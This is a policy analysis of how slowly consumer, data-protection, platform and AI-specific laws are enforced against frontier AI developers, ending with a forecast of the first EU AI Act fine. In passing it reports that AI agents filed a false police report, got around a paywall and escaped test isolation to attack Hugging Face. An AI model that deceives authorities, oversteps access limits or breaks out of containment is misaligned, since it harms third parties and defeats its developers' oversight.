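The FTC can enforce a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices against developers in every state, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach. It must first obtain an order, and it can seek penalties if the company then violates that order. Its investigations can also last for years without a public result. In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for documents about privacy and false statements about real people, and it had announced no case by the end of 2025.

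In mid-November 2026, four private organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, prepared a single suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents involving more than one developer. In one, an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in another, an agent got around a paywall to see Georgia vote counts.

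The groups also quote the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going very badly at about 25%, and Google DeepMind has published a paper describing harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These statements could help show that the developers foresaw the danger, but they don't prove that a particular business practice was unlawful.

Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement for private claimants since 2004. California's Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it held that an organization can qualify if it diverted its own resources to respond to the practice. Private claimants cannot collect civil penalties under the law, and these groups are asking only for an injunction. A judge may decline to grant one if it would mean setting complex economic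 policy, which seems a real risk when the request covers five of the largest AI developers.

### Data protection and platform law in Europe

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT much sooner than any American state. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after the chatbot's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The order was provisional, so it doesn't count as a sanction here.

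The authority announced its final decision in December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. It fined OpenAI €15 million and told the company to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, had not been open enough with users and had failed to report a data breach. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, which would put it far above the 1% threshold for a meaningful sanction.

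A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and seems to have annulled it a year later. If the delay ends only when a court upholds a sanction, it hasn't ended in Italy.

Italy would also probably find it harder to act so quickly against OpenAI again. The company had no main establishment in the EU when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act, as France had against Google. OpenAI has since set up a base in Dublin, and the Italian authority passed its file to the Irish one. Any national authority can still act against a developer without a European base. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its data practices. Two days later, after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, the authority blocked it from processing Italians' data.

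The Italian authority could ask where the training data came from and whether children could use the service, because the GDPR covers those subjects. Neither of its cases dealt directly with how capable or controllable the models were, so a developer could meet all the authority's demands and still have a model that could break out of a test environment.

In late December 2025, X users began using the platform's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and children. The European Commission opened formal proceedings about Grok under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026, about a month later. By then, Britain's Ofcom had opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and in California, Attorney General Rob Bonta had demanded that Grok's developer, xAI, stop producing such images.

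The Commission could use the Digital Services Act because X had built Grok into a platform that the Commission already supervised. It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them. The same model in a separate app with few European users would have escaped the Act's strictest duties. The Commission is not known to have announced a decision on Grok, and its first case against X took two years. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply in December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal, which is quick for legislation but much slower than opening a case under the existing law.

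### How the older laws compare with AI laws

The table includes the EU's AI Act for comparison. Florida's dates start from the university shooting in April 2025, and California's from OpenAI's disclosure. The results are as of early December 2026.

| Case | First public step | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI: data protection | Provisional order, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch | Fine after 25 months, apparently annulled |
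| EU and X: platform law | Formal proceedings, about a month after the Grok images | No known decision |
| Florida and OpenAI: consumer protection, nuisance and other claims | Subpoena announced after about a year | Suit after 13 months |
| California and OpenAI: unfair competition, nuisance | Investigation within 47 days | Suit after 118 days |
| EU, OpenAI and Anthropic: AI Act | Information requests by October 2026 | Formal proceedings possible in December or January |

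The older laws have been quicker to use than the AI Act, but by less than their age suggests. If the Commission opens cases in December or January over the July disclosures, it will have taken five or six months, while California took just under four. The AI Act only became enforceable in August, so most of that difference could disappear in the next case. SB 53 was already enforceable when the attack happened, and Bonta could have openly used either it or the older laws. His choice of the older laws suggests that SB 53 was less useful to him, at least for this incident.

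The older laws have wider coverage because neither the Unfair Competition Law nor the nuisance statute has a computing threshold or an exemption for models still in testing. Bonta therefore avoids the dispute over whether the AI Act applies before release, and he doesn't have to show that the attack fits one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

But Bonta has to persuade a judge that a law about dishonest traders or a nuisance statute from 1872 covers an AI experiment. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and Hugging Face is a single company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing continues to threaten any system connected to the internet. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California judges accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance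 judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

Older laws also tend to apply after the damage is done. Nuisance law is a partial exception, because a court can order a company to remove a continuing danger before it hurts anyone else. But officials must first know about the danger, and in this case they learned of it from an attack. The older laws do not require developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities or tell the state when a test goes wrong.

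Deception claims are also limited because they depend on what a company has said. A developer that says nothing about testing is harder to sue than one that promises careful testing and breaks the promise. SB 53 partly solves this by making the largest developers publish their safety frameworks. Those frameworks are public promises that a state can compare with the company's conduct in a consumer law case. SB 53 could therefore make consumer law more useful before anyone is penalized under SB 53 itself.

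A suit also binds only the companies that lose it. If Bonta wins, OpenAI will have to change its testing. Anthropic and Google will not have to, although they would be unwise to ignore the judgment. SB 53 and the AI Act impose duties on every developer above the threshold, without a separate case for each.

### From a filed suit to a sanction

California's suit has already brought OpenAI some bad publicity and legal fees, and it may make the company more careful, but it does not yet require OpenAI to change anything. Bonta still has to prove his accusations, and OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the two statutes don't cover its conduct even if the accusations are true. If the case continues, the parties will exchange evidence before a trial, and the loser can appeal. An investigation is an earlier stage, and the authority may close it without accusing anyone.

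Six days after suing OpenAI, Bonta still told his newsletter readers only that he had filed the suit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. He could ask for a preliminary injunction to restrict OpenAI's testing while the case continues. That might matter a great deal to the company, but it would be provisional, like Italy's 2023 order.

A full trial could take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over the mesh implants in May 2016 and won its judgment in January 2020, 44 months later. At that pace, the state would have a judgment against OpenAI in July 2030. SB 53 would reach the pooled set's median delay of 52 months in January 2030, so the older laws might not produce a litigated sanction any sooner. The lead paint case took much longer. Santa Clara County sued in 2000, and the manufacturers settled for $305 million in 2019, after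 a judge ordered them to pay $1.15 billion.

A settlement could bring a result much earlier, and a court-approved settlement would count as a sanction, as Sephora's did. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying books from pirate websites. Thirteen months later, a judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in which the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

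## What the delays imply for frontier AI developers

The EU's first fine on a provider of a general-purpose AI model will probably come around the end of 2028, and by then frontier developers will have replaced today's models several times. One could conclude that AI safety laws will arrive too late to matter. That argument needs four premises:

1. AI safety laws belong to the same reference class as the technology laws measured in the earlier sections.
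2. Their enforcement lags will therefore be similar.
3. A law binds a developer only after a meaningful sanction.
4. Frontier AI changes greatly within that time.

If all four claims are true, each law begins to bind developers only after the systems it was written for are obsolete. The weakest of the four is the claim that a law binds no one until someone is sanctioned, because firms change some of their conduct before anyone pays a fine. However, they mostly make changes that are cheap or that outsiders can easily see.

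### Whether past lags are a good guide

The pooled set of 25 laws may be the wrong comparison for AI safety laws. Most of the 25 cover thousands of firms, whereas AI safety laws are aimed at perhaps a dozen developers, and regulators already know which ones. The laws aimed at a few large platforms are more similar, and they had a median lag of 38 months from enactment to first enforcement, compared with 52 for the pooled set. That is a reason to use them as the reference class, but there are only six of them, two still unenforced, so their median could easily move by a year or more.

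Several things could make the AI Act's lag shorter than usual. The European Commission sent its first information requests 22 days after its powers began, and it had public incidents to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped guide the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on somebody else's model. Complaints can matter a great deal, as they did in France's case against Google.

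The Commission's experience helps less than it seems. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA) had that experience and a larger staff, whereas the AI Office is short of staff and qualified outside experts.

It is also harder to prove that a developer managed a risk badly than to prove that a website hid its privacy settings. French officials built their case against Google by creating an account and counting clicks. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 judging how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its results were much less conclusive even though Anthropic gave it unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations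 remained very uncertain how to combine it. A regulator would have to reach a similarly difficult finding against a company that disputed it, and then defend the finding in court.

However, the Commission can choose an easier case, such as a developer's failure to publish the required summary of its training data or a misleading answer to an information request. It can establish either breach without making an argument about catastrophic risk. The Commission's first DSA fine, on X, was also for simpler breaches. Technical difficulty is therefore more likely to affect what the first AI case is about than how long it takes.

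Political pressure delayed the Commission's first Digital Markets Act (DMA) fines by only weeks, and the Commission still fined Google in 2026. A threat of tariffs large enough to hurt European exporters might have more effect.

Repeal would remove the sanction altogether. The risk looks low for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, because EU legislators did not change those duties when they postponed others in 2026. The risk is higher for American state laws, which Congress could override, so a forecast for California's SB 53 has to include a real chance that the state never penalizes anyone under it.

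### What websites did before the first large fine

The GDPR is the best test of whether firms wait for a sanction before they comply. Its duties took effect on 25 May 2018, France fined Google in January 2019, and several research teams measured websites in the months between.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU. The sites had two years to prepare, but more than 60% made no changes to their privacy policies in 2016 or 2017, and half updated them in May 2018. The share showing a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% by the end of May, then by only 1.1 percentage points between June and November.

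These changes were mostly superficial. The team found that the amount of tracking had stayed the same and that only 37 sites had started asking for explicit consent before setting cookies.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, found a larger effect. They counted the outside technology firms, such as advertising networks, that more than 27,000 top websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these firms when the visitor lived in the EU. Sites that faced larger potential penalties dropped more of them, which is consistent with sites fearing fines, even though no regulator had yet fined anyone under the law.

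The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, according to the published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, except among advertising firms, the category regulators were examining most closely. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) describes a similar pattern. UK websites set 10% fewer third-party cookies on average after May 2018, but the number in 2019 was about the same as before the law.

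Simple before-and-after counts can miss an effect if tracking was increasing anyway. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, addressed this by comparing publishers subject to the GDPR with a control group outside it. Their sample covered 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking rose in both groups but less under the GDPR. They estimate that publishers subject to the law had about four fewer trackers each, or 14.79% fewer, than they would have had without it. The effect was strongest for trackers that collect and share personal data and weak for advertising trackers. Because the data include the eleven months after the Google fine, they can't show how much of the reduction would have lasted without the fine.

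The studies show that a law can change behavior before anyone is sanctioned. But the early compliance was concentrated around the date the law began to apply, went furthest in what visitors could see, and partly wore off where nobody was checking. Under an AI safety law that followed this pattern, developers would publish documents quickly but change their internal testing more slowly.

### Early compliance by AI developers

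The clearest early sign of changed conduct under the AI Act is the list of companies that have signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on general-purpose models. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. The signatures are only modest evidence, because companies also benefit from signing. As Christoph explains, the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more information requests.

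The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are weaker evidence still. In December 2025, shortly before the duty began, Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, when no such law existed. SB 53 probably did more to keep these companies publishing frameworks than to make them begin. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that a company can publish a framework and then interpret it narrowly.

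A year after the AI Act's duties began, some developers had still not published the required summary of their training data, which is among the easiest duties to meet and for outsiders to check. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says supervision was very cooperative until August 2026. He says the formal requests show that the AI Office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare.

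A formal investigation can change a company's conduct long before it ends. Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting documents and publishing preliminary findings, although he gives no measurements. TikTok, for example, withdrew its rewards feature within two days of a threatened suspension. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk without first establishing a breach, so such an order could bind the developer before any sanction.

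### When breaking the law pays

Economists usually describe deterrence as a comparison between the expected penalty and the gain from breaking the rule, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. With an allowance for delay, a company that cares only about money breaks the rule if

G > p × F / (1 + r)^t

G is the company's gain, F is the size of the penalty, p is the chance that the company has to pay it, t is the number of years until it pays, and r is the annual return it can earn on the money until then.

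A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act, or 3% of turnover. If the company sees a 25% chance of paying that much, the expected fine is €150 million. At a return of 10% a year, this is equivalent to €124 million today if the fine is two years away and €93 million if it is five years away. If skipping some safety tests would earn the company €100 million by getting a model to market sooner, doing so would be profitable with a fine expected in five years but not in two.

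In this example, lowering the chance of a fine from 25% to 18% weakens the threat slightly more than adding three years of delay. A long lag therefore weakens deterrence mainly by leading companies to believe they will never be penalized.

Delay weakens the deterrent even less when a company is growing fast. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so if turnover grows by more than 10% a year, the maximum grows faster than the discount reduces it. This calculation doesn't hold, though, for a developer that thinks the race to build more powerful AI will be over within two years. Such a company might give almost no weight to a fine in the third year.

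The expected fine under SB 53 hardly matters to frontier developers unless the state can prove many violations at once. Otherwise, the law's effect depends on publicity, lawsuits under other statutes, and companies' wish to be seen obeying it.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also restrict access to the EU market, a power it gained in August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). This is a stronger threat than a fine. If the invented developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, two months without European sales would cost it about €670 million, more than the maximum fine. But Cornelißen notes that before September 2026 the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over actual incidents. The Commission would presumably hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use at work, and developers know this.

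Deterrence also depends on whether regulators can detect violations. Anyone can count the cookies on a website, but outsiders can't see an AI developer's internal tests until someone reports them or something goes wrong. Developers with poor internal safeguards could therefore be less likely to be penalized than the websites in the GDPR studies, even if AI regulators are equally determined.

### How much AI changes during the wait

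METR's time horizon is the most convenient measure for converting months of delay into AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (March 2025) estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models at the time and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

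If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The table applies this to several of the lags measured earlier.

| Wait | Months | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR's start to the Google fine | 8 | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| DMA duties to the Apple and Meta fines | 13 | 12 times | 3.6 times |
| DSA duties to the fine on X | 27 | 181 times | 14 times |
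| Median from enactment to first sanction | 52 | About 22,000 times | 172 times |
| Median from enactment to first meaningful sanction | 63 | About 185,000 times | 512 times |

The lower rows are hard to take literally. If models start out able to do tasks that take a person 27 hours, then after 27 months of growth at the current rate they could do tasks that take about two and a half years of one person's work. After 52 months, the tasks would take about 300 years. Few tasks of that length exist, and nobody could time a person doing one.

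Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 100-fold in two years, but even a 10% change in the doubling time would make that about 67-fold or 170-fold.

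Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore relatively easy. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

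The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mainly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and says the people timed on them lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. Models do worse on messier tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised.

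Data from inside the companies suggest that AI agents can complete only much shorter tasks in real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which found that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They fail at three quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's agents manage internally, and 41 times longer for Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. His comparison relies on task lengths inferred from other benchmark scores, so the conversion may account for part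 of the gap.

Other evidence suggests that the trend could speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's central estimate as Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If that extrapolation were right, such AI would arrive before any likely date for the first AI Act fine. The public can't check METR's estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

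Even the cautious column of the table shows a large change over 27 months, so frontier AI will almost certainly look very different by the time of a first sanction. This change matters less than the argument implies, because these laws regulate companies rather than particular models. A developer's duties to test for danger, protect its models from theft and report incidents carry over to each new model. If the Commission ordered OpenAI in 2028 to isolate its tests properly, the order could still be useful even though the models that attacked Hugging Face had long been retired.

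A duty written around today's technology can still become outdated. This might happen to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations if models trained with less computation become equally dangerous. An enforcement order issued in 2028 also cannot undo a catastrophe that happened in 2027. The fourth premise is therefore a strong reason to act early against irreversible harm, but it gives little reason to think that late enforcement is useless.

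### Earlier laws or faster enforcement

Legislators who worry about the delay can try to pass laws sooner or to put them into effect faster. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, a simulation by Taeyoon Kim, comes down firmly on the side of passing them sooner. It represents the spread of the technology, S, and the coverage of the law, I, as two curves that rise from 0 to 1:

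S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.394/D)(t − L − D/2)))

Here t is the number of years since ChatGPT's launch, L is the time until the law enters into force, and D is the length of its rollout. The "social burden" is the area between the curves wherever the technology is ahead of the law. With L at 1.67 and D at 2, the burden is 1.51. Legislating a year earlier reduces it to 0.54, and halving the rollout reduces it to 1.05, the 64% and 30% cuts mentioned earlier.

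None of these numbers comes from observed harm. The speed of the technology curve is based on an estimate that the computing power used to train models doubles every six months, which is weak evidence of how many people or firms use them. Kim also assumes that all this technical growth immediately turns into social impact, and calls this a maximum-pressure scenario.

The assumption about enforcement matters most here. The calculation assumes that the law's coverage rises from 10% when the Act enters into force to 90% two years later, in August 2026. But the Commission only gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models that month, and it had not yet sanctioned anyone. If the rollout instead lasts until a first fine at the end of 2028, its length, D, is about 4.4 years. The same equations then give a cut of about 35% for legislating a year earlier and 41% for halving the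 rollout. The ranking reverses because halving the rollout now saves more than two years instead of one.

The simulation also treats a law passed earlier as just as good as one passed later. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, so a law finished a year sooner might not have covered frontier developers at all. Kim presents the percentages as illustrations of a general tendency, not predictions, and recommends starting with guidelines or other soft law instead of waiting for a perfect statute. The AI Act's code of practice is roughly this kind of soft law.

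### When the first AI Act fine may come

The table gives several ways to date the first fine on a provider of a general-purpose model. The first four rows count from 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began.

| Basis | Interval in months | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: start of duties to the Google fine | 8 | April 2027 |
| DMA: start of duties to the Apple and Meta fines | 13 | September 2027 |
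| DSA: start of duties to the fine on X | 27 | November 2028 |
| Pooled median from the power date | 24 | August 2028 |
| Pooled median from enactment, June 2024 | 52 | October 2028 |
| Middle of the Commission's six finished platform cases, if a case opens in January 2027 | 22 | November 2028 |

The two earliest dates already look unattainable for a case about safety. France had a complaint against Google on the first day and didn't need the company's internal documents. The Commission opened its DMA cases 18 days after the duties began, but four months after its AI Act powers began, it had opened none. To fine a developer by September 2027, it would have to finish a case opened in January within eight months, and its fastest platform cases took 13 months. At that pace, the fine would come in February 2028.

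A fine for ignoring an information request could come sooner. Ofcom fined 4chan for this seven months after the relevant duties began. More than 30 companies have received requests under the AI Act, but the Commission would have to send a second, stricter request before it could fine them, so even this kind of fine is unlikely before the second half of 2027. It might also go to a little-known developer and have no effect on OpenAI or Anthropic.

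Both dates from the pooled data are slightly too early, because the AI Act has already gone longer without a sanction than the laws that regulators enforced fastest. Among laws with no sanction four months after enforcement powers began, the median time from that start to the first sanction is 25 months, which would put the AI Act's first sanction in September 2028. Among laws with no sanction 29 months after enactment, the median time from enactment is 62 months, which would put it in August 2029.

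The Commission could also close its first cases without a fine by accepting binding commitments, and a developer under investigation would have good reason to offer them. A dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing could add months, as could the separate procedural rules the Commission needs before it can fine anyone.

A reasonable forecast is a 10% chance of a fine by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. These probabilities are a judgement based on the dates above, and there seems to be no public forecast to compare them with. The most useful new evidence will be the date the Commission opens its first formal case. If it hasn't opened one by the middle of 2027, its usual pace would put the first fine in the spring of 2029.
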